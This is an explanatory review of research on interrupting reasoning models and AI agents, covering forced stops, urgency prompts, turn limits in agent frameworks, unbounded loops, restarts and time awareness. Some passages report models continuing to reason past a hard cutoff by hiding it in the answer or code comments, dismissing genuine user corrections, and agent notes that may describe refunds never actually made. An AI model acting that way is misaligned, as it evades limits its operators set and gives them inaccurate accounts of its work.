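### Reasoning that continues in the answer

After an early hard interrupt on the AIME or programming problems, models often wrote much longer answers than usual, sometimes ten times as long. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage, because the model keeps reasoning in the part of the reply meant for the answer.

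The stricter version of the hard interrupt shortened answers on mathematics problems but also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the leaked reasoning had helped the model reach correct answers. It had little effect on programming problems, because a model can continue reasoning in a program's comments, which the computer ignores. In one case, a model had to decide which roads are essential to the shortest route through a network. It filled dozens of lines of the required code with comments in which it proposed a condition, found a counterexample, wrote that it was stuck and tried again.

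Leakage makes forced stops appear to save more tokens than they do. Suppose a model would normally think for 10,000 tokens and answer in 500. The software cuts its thinking at 3,000 tokens, and the answer grows to 5,000. Counting only thinking tokens gives a saving of 70%, but the total falls from 10,500 to 8,000, a saving of 24%. Wu and colleagues criticize published charts of accuracy against thinking tokens because they treat the length of the answer as small and constant.

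A developer who needs a reply by a fixed time must therefore limit the answer as well. But this limit can cut off a leaking model before it states its decision, which brings back the problem of truncated replies.

The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, leaked reasoning in a different order, often giving its answer at once and reasoning about it afterwards. In one run, the question was how old Caroline is if she is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. Forced to answer, the model put 12 in the box. It then explained that Ben is 8 and Caroline is 24, and put 24 in a second box. Software would record a different decision from this reply depending on whether it read the first box or the last.

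Shorter reasoning doesn't prevent leakage. Chain of Draft, which has the model write its thoughts as brief notes, often shortened Qwen3-8B's output. But when Wu and colleagues cut the notes off at 30%, the model's answers were still 1.4 times their normal length on the AIME and 6.3 times on the programming problems.

### Asking a model to hurry

A soft interrupt leaves the model free to decide how much more thinking to do. Wu and colleagues inserted a short passage into the model's reasoning, written in the first person as if the model had produced it. It stated that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish its reasoning promptly. (Deadlines that a user announces in a conversation are a separate matter, covered later.)

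Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less after this passage, while the amount Magistral wrote changed little. When the passage came 90% of the way through the thinking, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they were nearly done but used tokens discussing the request. Accuracy stayed close to normal on the two easier problem sets.

Accuracy on the AIME and programming problems sometimes fell by up to 30%. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call panic, where the model stops thinking almost immediately after the request. They count a run as panic if the model ends its thinking after using less than 1% of its remaining tokens, which means fewer than 300 if it has 30,000 left. The inserted passage asks for an answer "without delay", so a model that stops at once is following it rather literally.

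GPT-OSS-20B panicked more than the other two main models. These are its rates:

| Point at which the request came | AIME | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but changing it makes little difference on the AIME. At the 30% point, the rate is 30.0% with a threshold of 0.5% and 30.5% with a threshold of 2%. So the model tended either to stop within a few tokens or to continue for much longer.

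In a caption, Wu and colleagues attribute over 90% of the new errors to panic, while in the main text they attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to it. Both figures make panic the main cause, but the paper doesn't reconcile them. They may measure different things, since a request to hurry can also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which reduces the total loss but not the number of new errors.

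Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of runs, compared with about 31% for the 20-billion-parameter version. The 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model also followed the request more faithfully than the smaller version, and lost substantial accuracy on the AIME when the request came early. Chain of Draft raised Qwen3-8B's panic rate on the AIME from 3.8% to 13.1%.

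In one example of panic, the model had nearly finished a lottery problem. A player picks four numbers from ten and wins a prize if at least two match the four drawn. The model had to find the probability that all four match, given that the player won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 15 match none of the player's numbers and 80 match exactly one, which leaves 115 winning draws. One of them matches all four numbers, so the probability is 1/115.

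GPT-OSS had already found the 115 and was checking it by a second method when the request came. It ended its thinking and repeated the correct counts in its answer, but then wrote that 1/210 divided by 115/210 is 1/105 instead of 1/115. It had enough information to decide, but without the request it might have had time to catch the error.

A hard interrupt lets the developer control when the model stops thinking, but the answer that follows may be long. A soft interrupt lets the model finish a step it has nearly completed, but it may also make the model stop thinking immediately, as a hard interrupt would, when the developer didn't ask for that. With GPT-OSS on the AIME, early requests to hurry were the riskiest.

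Developers often cannot use either method with commercial models, because both require software that can read the model's thinking and write into it. Wu and colleagues could not test closed models because their providers don't allow this. Instead, they turned off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had it write its thinking as part of its visible reply. Leakage and panic appeared there too. However, the model performs far below its normal level in this mode, so the test is weak evidence about how it behaves with internal reasoning turned on.

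### New information during a run

The abstract of the same paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 60%. That figure comes from experiments in which the problem changed while the model was thinking, not from time limits. An agent would face such a change if a customer sent a sharper photo after it had started to weigh her claim.

Wu and colleagues altered numbers or conditions in each problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then inserted a correction. Accuracy fell more when the correction came later. Models often questioned whether the correction was genuine and kept working on the altered version, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. Such cases made up roughly 80% of the errors after an update.

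It helped to add a few sentences, again in the model's own voice, stating that the user had provided the update and that the reasoning now had to take it into account. This removed the problem on the two easier sets but only reduced it on the AIME and on programming problems. Continuing from the old reasoning usually took fewer tokens than starting again. But for an important decision, a late photo may justify starting again, because the accuracy lost by correcting late can matter more than the tokens saved.

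### Not finishing and not knowing

When a run ends without an answer, the model may have been able to answer but never stopped reasoning, or it may have been unable to answer at all. Forcing an answer helps only in the first case. A comparison in *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) can be used to estimate how much each case matters.

*ThinkBit* is about compressing models. A model's parameters are numbers that normally take 16 bits each, and rounding most of them to two or three bits makes the model smaller. Sukthanker and Cameron tested several compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. They either stopped the thinking after a fixed number of tokens and asked for an answer, or let the model run to 32,000 tokens without forcing an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these versions.

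| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Forced at 1,000 | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | Unforced, up to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Q2_K (an existing compressed file) | 41.4 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS (a smaller existing file) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| *ThinkBit*, before its last training stage | 40.4 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 40.6 |
| *ThinkBit*, after its last training stage | 42.2 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 39.0 |

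Q2_K scored 41.4% when forced to answer at 16,000 tokens, but only 27.8% when it could run twice as long. The 13.6-point gap means that on at least 68 of the 500 problems, the model had not finished by 16,000 tokens but gave the right answer when forced to. The uncompressed model got only one more answer right when allowed to run on, so failure to finish was hardly a problem for it.

Forcing an answer doesn't close the rest of the gap. At 16,000 tokens, Q2_K is still 48.6 points behind the uncompressed model because it gives wrong answers. In the extreme case, UD-IQ2_XXS, a forced answer raises the score only from 2.8% to 3.8%, so nearly all of the model's problem is that it can't do the mathematics. A developer whose agent often fails to decide can test whether forced answers are worth having by taking a small sample of unfinished runs where she knows the right decision, forcing an answer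 in each, and counting how many are correct.

The right limit also depends on the model. Q2_K did as well after 1,000 tokens of thinking as after 16,000, so a developer could cut it off early and save most of the compute. The same limit would lower the uncompressed model's score by 16 points. However, Wu and colleagues found the worst leakage under strict hard interrupts in this same small model, so the thinking budgets may understate how much it reasoned, and some of the 74.2% score at 1,000 tokens may come from reasoning after the cut.

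Raising the temperature also recovered most of what Q2_K lost. The runs in the table used temperature 0, where loops are most common. In a separate test, Sukthanker and Cameron raised the temperature to 0.6, and Q2_K reached 41.9% without forced answers. For this model, the higher temperature helped about as much as a forced stop. It makes sense to try a higher temperature first because it lets the model finish its own reasoning, but a limit is still necessary for runs that loop anyway.

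### When a later cut gives a worse answer

The theory of anytime algorithms assumes that more time never makes the answer worse. The version of *ThinkBit* in the last row of the table is an exception. With a forced answer, its score fell from 44.4% at 4,000 tokens to 39.2% at 16,000. Another version, which Sukthanker and Cameron compressed by a simpler method, fell from 36.6% to 28.8%, a net loss of 39 problems out of 500 after up to 12,000 more tokens of thinking. Differences of a point or two in these results may well be due to chance, but a drop this large is harder to explain that way.

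The scores alone don't show why this happens. A model may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Or it may fall into a loop, so that the software asks for an answer after thousands of tokens of repetition, which are a poor basis for one. A comparison of two versions of *ThinkBit* fits the loop explanation. Later cuts did not make results worse for the version before the last training stage, but they did for the version after it. In a separate test with sampled tokens, the version after that stage also finished 18.4 percentage points fewer of its runs. This is only one pair of versions, and the last training stage may have changed other things too. Forcing an answer at several points in each run and checking whether the right answer appeared and then vanished would settle the matter.

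If accuracy can fall with more reasoning, a developer cannot assume that the latest answer is the best. In the scheme of Bernstein and colleagues, an interrupted program returns the best result from any finished run. They assume that longer runs are never worse, so this is the same as the result of the longest finished run. Without that assumption, the program needs a way to compare answers. It can compare distances for a delivery route or run tests on software. A refund agent that leaned towards approval after 1,000 tokens and towards rejection after 4,000 has no such measure. The developer could save both answers and send the claim to a person whenever they differ, which takes staff time but avoids guessing which answer is better.

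Training might make models more reliable when someone stops them early. Wu and colleagues propose, but did not test, further training with simulated interruptions that rewards correct answers and penalizes leakage and panic. This reward could favor models that keep a provisional answer ready, as an anytime algorithm does. It would also need to favor honest answers such as "the photo doesn't show whether the kettle is cracked", because a model trained to answer on demand could otherwise learn to guess sooner.

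## What happens when an agent reaches its turn limit

An agent stopped between turns may already have issued a refund or written to a customer, whereas cutting off a single chain of reasoning loses only text. After a forced stop, the developer therefore needs to know what the agent has done as well as what it decided. Most developers run their agents on a framework, which is ready-made software that handles the loop around the model. Frameworks differ in what they return when an agent reaches its turn limit.

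### Where the limit sits

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the loop in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. As in Anthropic's loop, a reply that calls no tools is the final output and ends the run. After a tool call or a handoff to another agent, the loop repeats. If the run then exceeds its turn limit, the SDK raises an error.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) formally proves that a turn limit stops an agent's loop, as long as every model call and tool call returns. This holds even if the developer forgets to give the agent any way to finish, though the agent then uses all its turns on every run. A cap of $n$ turns also limits the cost to $n$ times the price of the most expensive call, which is usually one of the last because the model rereads a growing history on every turn.

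In OpenAI's toolkit, the limit applies to one run, and a run ends whenever the agent replies to the user. If the refund agent asks for a photo of the kettle, its question counts as a final output, and the customer's answer starts a new run with a new count. An agent that asks for one more photo after every answer will never reach the limit, however low it is. To limit the whole claim, the shop has to count turns across runs. LangChain, another framework, has an add-on called *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* that can limit both a single run and the entire conversation.

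The unit that a limit counts can also be misleading. In LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of connected steps, the limit counts "super-steps", or rounds of one or more steps that run together. The default in the JavaScript version is 25, according to LangChain. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Another user, who had read the source code, replied that a model call uses one super-step and a whole batch of simultaneous tool calls also uses one. By that count, the run used about 34 super-steps.

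By the same calculation, the default limit of 25 super-steps allows 12 model calls. If the developer adds a step before each model call, for example to shorten the history, each call uses three super-steps instead of two, and the same limit allows only eight. The agent then has a third fewer chances to reach a decision.

### What the shop gets back

LangGraph and OpenAI's toolkit both raise an error at the limit by default. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports having no way to retrieve the last tool result after the error, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. The developer tried one more pass and got the same error.

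For the kettle claim, this is worst when the agent enters the refund on its last permitted turn. The customer's money is on its way, but the shop's program has received an error instead of a ruling. If the program records the claim as failed, staff may pay it again.

A developer can prepare for the turn limit by saving the agent's state after each super-step. According to the reply to nirgi, the saved messages survive the error, and the developer can later resume the run with a higher limit. But if the agent is supposed to put its ruling in a separate field, that field stays empty, because the model only fills it in on its final turn. The shop can see that the agent found the order and asked for a photo, but the shop still has to make the decision.

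Both companies also let the developer return a fixed message instead of an error. OpenAI's example is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." LangChain's add-on inserts an artificial agent message stating that the run exceeded its limit. A fixed message is better for the customer than silence, but she gets the same one whether the agent did nothing or paid her £60. If she doesn't know she has been paid, she may well file the claim again. The developer can avoid this by checking the run's history for a completed refund before choosing the message.

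When a run reaches its limit, AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, returns an ordinary result that contains the messages so far and a reason for stopping. Microsoft's *Termination* illustrates this with a writer agent and a critic agent that work on a haiku about Paris. The limit is three messages, including the user's request. The writer produces a poem, the critic asks for a change, and the run ends before the writer can respond. When the developer continues the run, the writer revises the poem and the critic approves it, but the run goes on to a third message, in which the writer says thank you.

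If the refund agent worked with a checker in this way, the first result would contain a proposed approval followed by an objection. A program that used the last ruling in the messages would pay a claim the checker had just questioned.

Microsoft's remedy adds a second condition to the limit, so the run ends after ten messages or when the critic writes "APPROVE", whichever comes first. A plain text match can end the run by mistake, because "I can't APPROVE this without a photo" also contains the word. Microsoft also demonstrates a safer method, in which the critic approves by calling a tool.

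AutoGen checks these conditions only after an agent has finished its response, so its time limit can't interrupt a tool that hangs during the response. The tool's own timeout can, but a timeout during a payment leaves the shop unsure whether the payment went through, so someone has to check the payment system before trying again.

By default, none of the three frameworks makes the model decide when it reaches the limit. LangChain's separate limit on tool calls comes closest. By default, it blocks further calls to the restricted tools with an error message and leaves the model to choose when to stop. A refund agent that has used up its order lookups can still decide based on what it found, but it can also keep requesting lookups and getting errors, so it needs a limit on model calls too.

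A GitHub user called thomas-lab-openai proposed a stricter approach for OpenAI's toolkit, in which the model would get one final turn after the limit with its tools switched off. It would have to write a reply, but the reply could still be a request for another photo. A developer can build a similar step in LangGraph, where the agent's program can read how many steps remain. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* uses that number to end the run early and return its state. The shop could use the number to reserve the last model call for a ruling. It would have to switch off the refund tool before that call, so that the agent doesn't start a payment it has no turn left to report.

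### Loops that the limit does not cover

A limit stops only the loop whose passes it counts. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents with another loop that has no limit. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route through the program that leads from a step's result back to the same step.

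One example is from a project called bisheng. Part of its code sends requests to models made by the company Moonshot. If the model asks for a web search, the code adds the model's message and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops asking for searches, and the code sets no maximum number of passes and no timeout.

A ten-turn limit would not restrict the number of searches made by an agent built with this code. The search loop is inside the function the agent uses to call its model, so the framework would count any number of searches as one model call in one turn.

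A turn limit can also apply to an inner loop but not to the outer loop that repeats it. Suppose the refund agent may take five turns per attempt, and a second agent checks its ruling and sends it back if it finds a fault. If the checker can send the ruling back any number of times, the total number of turns has no limit, even though each attempt does. With a maximum of four attempts, the refund agent takes at most 20 turns. To limit the total, the system has to count something that happens every time the outer loop repeats, without resetting the count between repeats.

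Hou and colleagues wrote a program that looks for uncovered loops by analyzing code without running it. It flagged 340 candidates in 6,549 Python agent projects, and a language model discarded most of these, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six cases, the program had missed an existing limit.

The most common pattern, found in 17 of the 68 failures, was retrying without a limit. In one project, the code requests a plan from the model and repeats the request whenever it can't parse the reply or a later check rejects the plan. Another 16 were tool loops like the one in bisheng, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

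The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents loop. Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code, which can show that a loop has no effective limit but not that it has ever run for long. Their method also missed some failures. They found seven more when they checked the extra alerts from two simpler methods. In two repeat runs, the language model kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

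More importantly, the count leaves out loops that code analysis can't detect. An agent that searches the shop's policy in slightly different words on every turn runs on the same code as one that finds the right clause on the second search. They differ in what the model writes during the run. Hou and colleagues' definition of failure excludes agents that keep looping until a working limit stops them. To find these loops, the developer has to monitor the agent while it runs.

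### Detecting a loop during a run

One simple rule is to compare each tool call, including its arguments, with the agent's recent calls and raise an alarm if the same call appears, say, three times. The comparison should cover several turns, because an agent that alternates between an order page and a policy page never makes the same call twice in a row.

The developer can instead automate the test for progress described earlier. The software keeps a list of open questions, such as who the customer is, which order she means and whether the photo shows the damage. It raises an alarm if several turns pass without an answer to any of them. The length of the agent's notes is a poor substitute, since the history in bisheng grows on every pass of the loop, whether or not a question has been answered.

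The two rules make different mistakes:

| What the agent does | Repeated-action rule | Progress rule | Is it stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up an unchanged order six times in a minute | Alarm | Alarm | Yes |
| Checks every ten minutes whether the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle | Alarm | Alarm | No |
| Searches the policy in six different wordings and finds nothing new | No alarm | Alarm | Yes |
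| Reads six pages of policy and finds the relevant clause on the last | No alarm | Alarm | No |
| Keeps marking the photo question as settled and then reopening it | Alarm, if it looks back far enough | No alarm, if any change counts | Yes |

The second row is polling, which means checking a slow service repeatedly until its answer changes. Neither rule can distinguish polling from a loop, even if both alarms are required. Comparing the results of the calls doesn't help either, because a healthy poll returns "not yet scanned" every time until the last. The developer can fix this by moving the wait into the tool. The agent then makes one call, and the tool checks the warehouse every ten minutes and returns when the kettle arrives or a deadline passes. Repeated calls to the warehouse are then a better sign of trouble.

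Harmless repetition can also cause false reports in code analysis. When Hou and colleagues switched off the part of their program that recognizes ordinary loops, such as reading a long list page by page, false reports rose from 6 to 41.

When an alarm goes off, the software could block the repeated call and return a message that the model already has the answer, instead of ending the run. If the alarm was false, blocking the call wastes one turn, while ending the run may mean that no decision is made.

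### Starting again

If a run is stuck, it may be better to abandon it and start a new one. Suppose 70% of runs finish in three turns and the other 30% never finish. The shop stops each run after five turns and starts again until one finishes. If the runs are independent, each attempt takes $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5 = 3.6$ turns on average, and the shop needs $1/0.7$ attempts on average. The expected total is

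$$\frac{0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5}{0.7} \approx 5.1 \text{ turns}.$$

A cap of ten raises the average to 7.3 turns, and a cap of three lowers it to 4.3. With a cap of two, no run finishes. Restarts also make better use of a fixed number of turns. One run of ten turns finishes 70% of the time, but two runs of up to five turns produce at least one finished run 91% of the time, since both fail in only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of cases.

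Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved the classical result on restarts in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. If the probabilities of the different running times are known, restarting at the same well-chosen time limit every time minimizes the expected time. If the probabilities are unknown, the limits 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on keep the expected time within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. This sequence keeps returning to short runs, in case a fresh start is enough, but also tries longer ones.

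Restarts can change the decision when an agent doesn't always give correct answers. Under the rules described earlier, the refund agent can reject a claim in three turns but needs at least five to approve one. Suppose that without a limit it would approve a particular claim in 60% of runs and reject it in 40%. With a cap of three turns and unlimited restarts, it always eventually rejects the claim, after 2.5 attempts on average. The cap has to allow enough turns for every permitted decision, even if the agent would finish sooner with a lower cap.

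The calculation also assumes that each run's chance of success is independent of earlier runs. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, a new run on the same input will tend to repeat the old one. The input itself may also cause the loop. If the 30% are claims with a missing receipt, and the agent keeps looking for the receipt, every new run will get stuck too. Unlimited restarts would then be another retry loop of the kind Hou and colleagues found most often.

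In practice, only some claims may be impossible to finish. Suppose 20% of claims lack a receipt and never finish, while each run on the other 80% finishes with probability 7/8. Overall, 70% of first runs still finish. But two thirds of the claims that fail lack a receipt, so a second run has only a 29% chance of finishing. After two failures, 94% of the remaining claims lack a receipt, and a third run finishes about 5% of the time. In this case, one restart may be worthwhile, but after a second failure the shop should ask the customer for the receipt or refer the claim to a person.

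Restarts are also unsafe if the first run has already done something that the second might repeat. Looking up an order twice is harmless, but entering a £60 refund twice costs the shop £60. The usual protection is to give each refund request an identifier and have the payment system ignore a second request with the same one. The identifier should come from the claim, because the model might make up a different one on each run. This doesn't work for messages, because the shop can't take back a message telling the customer her refund was approved if the agent rejects the claim on the second run.

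Resuming the old run avoids some of this, because the agent still has a record of what it did. OpenAI lists several outside systems that can preserve an agent's progress through failures and restarts. But the record also contains the loop, and even a stronger model may continue it, as Pipis and colleagues found with long repetitive transcripts. The shop could instead start a new run with the original claim and a short list of completed actions. That list should come from the shop's payment and message records, since the agent's notes may describe a refund that it planned but never entered.

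## What agents do when told that time is running out

A turn limit stops an agent whether or not the agent knows about it. An agent that knows could use its last turns to rule on the claim instead of asking for another photo. Whether it does depends on the model and on how it learns about the limit. The limit may also change what the agent decides, which matters more to the customer than getting the ruling two turns sooner.

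### A job offer against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, such as salary, vacation and starting date, and each had a private table of the points it would get for each outcome. Some trades help both sides. An August start with ten days' vacation gives each agent 4,000 points on those two issues, while an October start with no vacation gives each 1,200. On every turn an agent sends a message and a proposal, and the other can accept, counter, or walk away to an outside option worth 4,500 points.

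The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, so a message of 100 words cost 40 seconds. Both agents knew the total time and the speaking rate from the start, but had no clock. In half the negotiations they got no further information about time. In the other half, each incoming message began with a countdown such as "(137 seconds left)". These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT when the experiment began:

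| Deadline | Told the deadline once | Shown a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Altogether, 12 of 300 negotiations succeeded without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it.

The agents without a countdown had enough messages to reach a deal. They exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and when Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five messages, 99% of negotiations succeeded. With limits of five to nine messages, the success rate was between 98% and 100%, and in all five failures one agent had chosen its outside option. The comparison isn't exact, because long messages use up time under a clock but make no difference under a turn limit. But it rules out the explanation that the model can't negotiate in a short conversation.

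In most of the failed negotiations, the agents had a good offer but didn't accept it. The last proposal was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, while their outside options came to 9,000. The deadline instruction didn't specify what would happen to the points if time ran out, so the agents may not have known how much they stood to lose.

The countdown mainly made the agents more willing to accept offers. With it, 4.5% of messages led to an agreement, compared with 0.6% without it. For an offer of the same value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were about six times higher with the countdown. The agents' messages became only slightly shorter, falling from an average of 93 words to 87, which saves about two seconds per message.

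### Other models

Sehgal and colleagues tested ten model configurations, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of them. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, did best, reaching deals in 45% of negotiations without a countdown and 72% with one. GPT-5-mini went from 12% to 27%. Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off stayed at about 31%.

With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 3% of negotiations when it was given a countdown and in none when it wasn't. It wrote about 2,500 tokens of thinking before each message, so it sent only two messages per negotiation. GPT-5 had the same problem. When time is short, a model that reasons at length may run out of time before its better reasoning can help it reach a deal.

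Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that it may be weak at this negotiation. But with its reasoning turned off, its messages averaged about 200 words and used up 80 seconds each, so it could send only about three before time ran out. A run with a turn limit would show whether the cause was weak negotiating or too little time, but they report turn limits only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. In a second negotiation, over a job as an animator, that model closed no deals without a countdown and at most 5% with one, too few to say much about how far a countdown helps in other negotiations.

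### Countdowns, reminders and urgency

The countdown shows an agent how much time remains, but it also reminds the agent that there is a deadline. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate these effects. In one test, they repeated the total time on every turn without saying how much remained. In another, they told the agents to estimate the remaining time before each move. They collected new baselines with each test because GPT-5.1-chat-latest can change without notice. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

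| Model | What the agents got | Deadline stated once | With this addition | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total time repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total time repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Total time repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
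| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the total helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did. Tracking time worked better than the countdown for one model, worse for another, and not at all for the third.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when every incoming message began with "(Deadline approaching--act with urgency.)" than when it was given a countdown in seconds. This cue appeared from the first reply onwards, when most of the time was still left, so it did not tell the model how much time remained. The model could evidently settle quickly, but it often failed to do so when it was told only the number of seconds left.

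Constant urgency is riskier for a refund agent than in the negotiation, where nearly any deal was better than none and more acceptances meant better results. A refund agent can decide a claim too early, for instance before the customer has sent her photo. Requests to hurry can also backfire badly, as when GPT-OSS-20B abandoned its reasoning on competition problems. A countdown at least lets the agent wait while there is time. LangGraph already gives the agent's program the number of steps left, so a developer could show that number to the model.

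### What the clock measured

The time deducted for speaking is simulated, but the clock also seems to have counted the real time the models took to write. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B spoke about 94 words per negotiation, which takes less than 40 seconds at 150 words a minute, yet it still ran out of time under deadlines of four to six minutes. The results therefore depend partly on the speed of each provider's servers, and the same model might close more deals on faster hardware.

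The formula agents were given for tracking time may help explain why tracking it worked so unevenly. Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to divide the number of words exchanged by 2.5 to estimate the elapsed seconds. In the original runs without a countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest exchanged 627 words per negotiation, or 251 seconds of speech, when the average deadline was 300 seconds, so the formula was nearly right for this model. GPT-5-mini exchanged 378 words, or 151 seconds, and spent much of the rest of its time on reasoning, which the formula doesn't count. An agent that followed the formula would have thought it had about half its time left when the deadline came.

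That can't be the whole explanation. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5-mini without the speaking charge. This time, agents told the deadline only once reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations, but agents told to track time did so in only 21%, 52% and 60% at the three deadlines. Perhaps the calculation took too long, or the estimates misled the agents in some other way.

The countdown also helps without the speaking charge, though GPT-5.1-chat-latest then needed shorter deadlines to be under any pressure. With 30 seconds, it closed 1% of deals without a countdown and 84% with one. With 60 seconds, it closed 83% and 96%, and with two minutes or more it always closed. A countdown helps most when the agent has just enough time to finish, and the shop would have to find out which deadlines those are for its own agent. There is no human comparison, so people told a deadline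 only once might do badly too.

### Whether agents work faster when hurried

Besides accepting sooner, an agent under a deadline could write less. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without an added plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With the plea, the models wrote on average 11% less on common-sense questions, 8% less on school arithmetic and 6% less on graduate-level science. Accuracy hardly changed on the common-sense and arithmetic questions.

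On the science questions, five of the six models scored slightly higher when hurried. QwQ-32B, for example, rose from 59.5% to 62.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may cut out unnecessary reasoning. But the set has only 198 questions, so QwQ-32B's gain amounts to about six questions and might not appear on another set. A shorter answer also doesn't prove that a model has a sense of time. "Quickly" and "briefly" often occur in similar requests, so a model could learn to write less in response to either.

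In the same study, Wang and colleagues built a game called BombRush, in which an agent has 300 seconds to find a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent moves one square at a time, and after each step it receives the bomb's distance and direction and the number of seconds left. Every token the agent writes uses up time, at a rate set separately for each model so that models that naturally write more aren't at a disadvantage. For comparison, the agents also searched for a treasure with no time limit.

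| Model | Success without a limit | Success with the bomb | Tokens per step without a limit | Tokens per step with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 89% | 238 | 287 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 85% | 60 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67% | 78% | 580 | 673 |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 96% | 2,472 | 2,624 |

All four models wrote more per step with the bomb than without it. Llama and QwQ wrote less as the clock ran down, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models adapt to time pressure. But the pressure was mild, since successful runs ended with more than half the time left and few runs timed out. With 100 runs per setting, none of the changes in success rate is clearly larger than chance.

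Wang and colleagues also made a harder version, in which the bomb moves and the agent has to give up a step to locate it. In this version, 10% to 30% of runs timed out, mainly because the agents did not shorten their reasoning enough.

The agents' reasoning texts suggest one reason for this. In the easier bomb game, Llama mentioned that time was short in 64% of its texts, but it recognized in only 2% that writing less would save time. The distilled DeepSeek model made that connection in 28% of its texts, and in 44% in the harder game. Writing that time is running out also uses up time, so it helps only if the agent then writes less. Qwen hardly ever mentioned time in either game, although it ran out of time in 30% of its runs in the harder one, more often than any other model. Qwen wrote briefly, but this gave it no advantage because the game deducted more time per token for Qwen than for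 the other models.

### Judging time without a clock

An agent may have to work out for itself how much time it has used. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (2026) tests this in Claude Code and Codex, which run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as coding agents. In one test, the agents had to predict how many minutes they would need to rebuild a piece of software from its compiled version and manual, and then rebuild it.

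Claude Opus 4.8 predicted that its tasks would take 99 minutes on average, and they took 85. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for almost every task, and Claude's predictions were closer because its work happened to take about that long. When Claude finished in under 25 minutes, its predictions were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

Newer models also overestimated their time, Claude Fable 5 by a factor of three and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of seven on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The errors were largest on short tasks. An agent that expects a 20-minute job to take 90 minutes might respond to a half-hour deadline by skipping tests it had time to run. The study did not test this, because its agents had no deadline. It left the question of whether agents can work for a set time to later experiments.

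Agents were much better at judging how long they had already worked, when they could find evidence. With a tool that reported elapsed time, they were right almost every time. Without it, they were off by only a few percentage points, because their records contained many other clues, such as file dates and test running times. The estimates got considerably worse when the experimenters gave the models a reconstructed transcript outside the usual software. Removing every mention of time from that transcript doubled the errors.

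A refund agent's record may contain few such clues, especially if the only long delays are waits for the customer to reply. The model does no work during a wait, so it can't tell from the length of the conversation whether the customer took ten minutes or three days. The shop can solve this by putting the time on every message.

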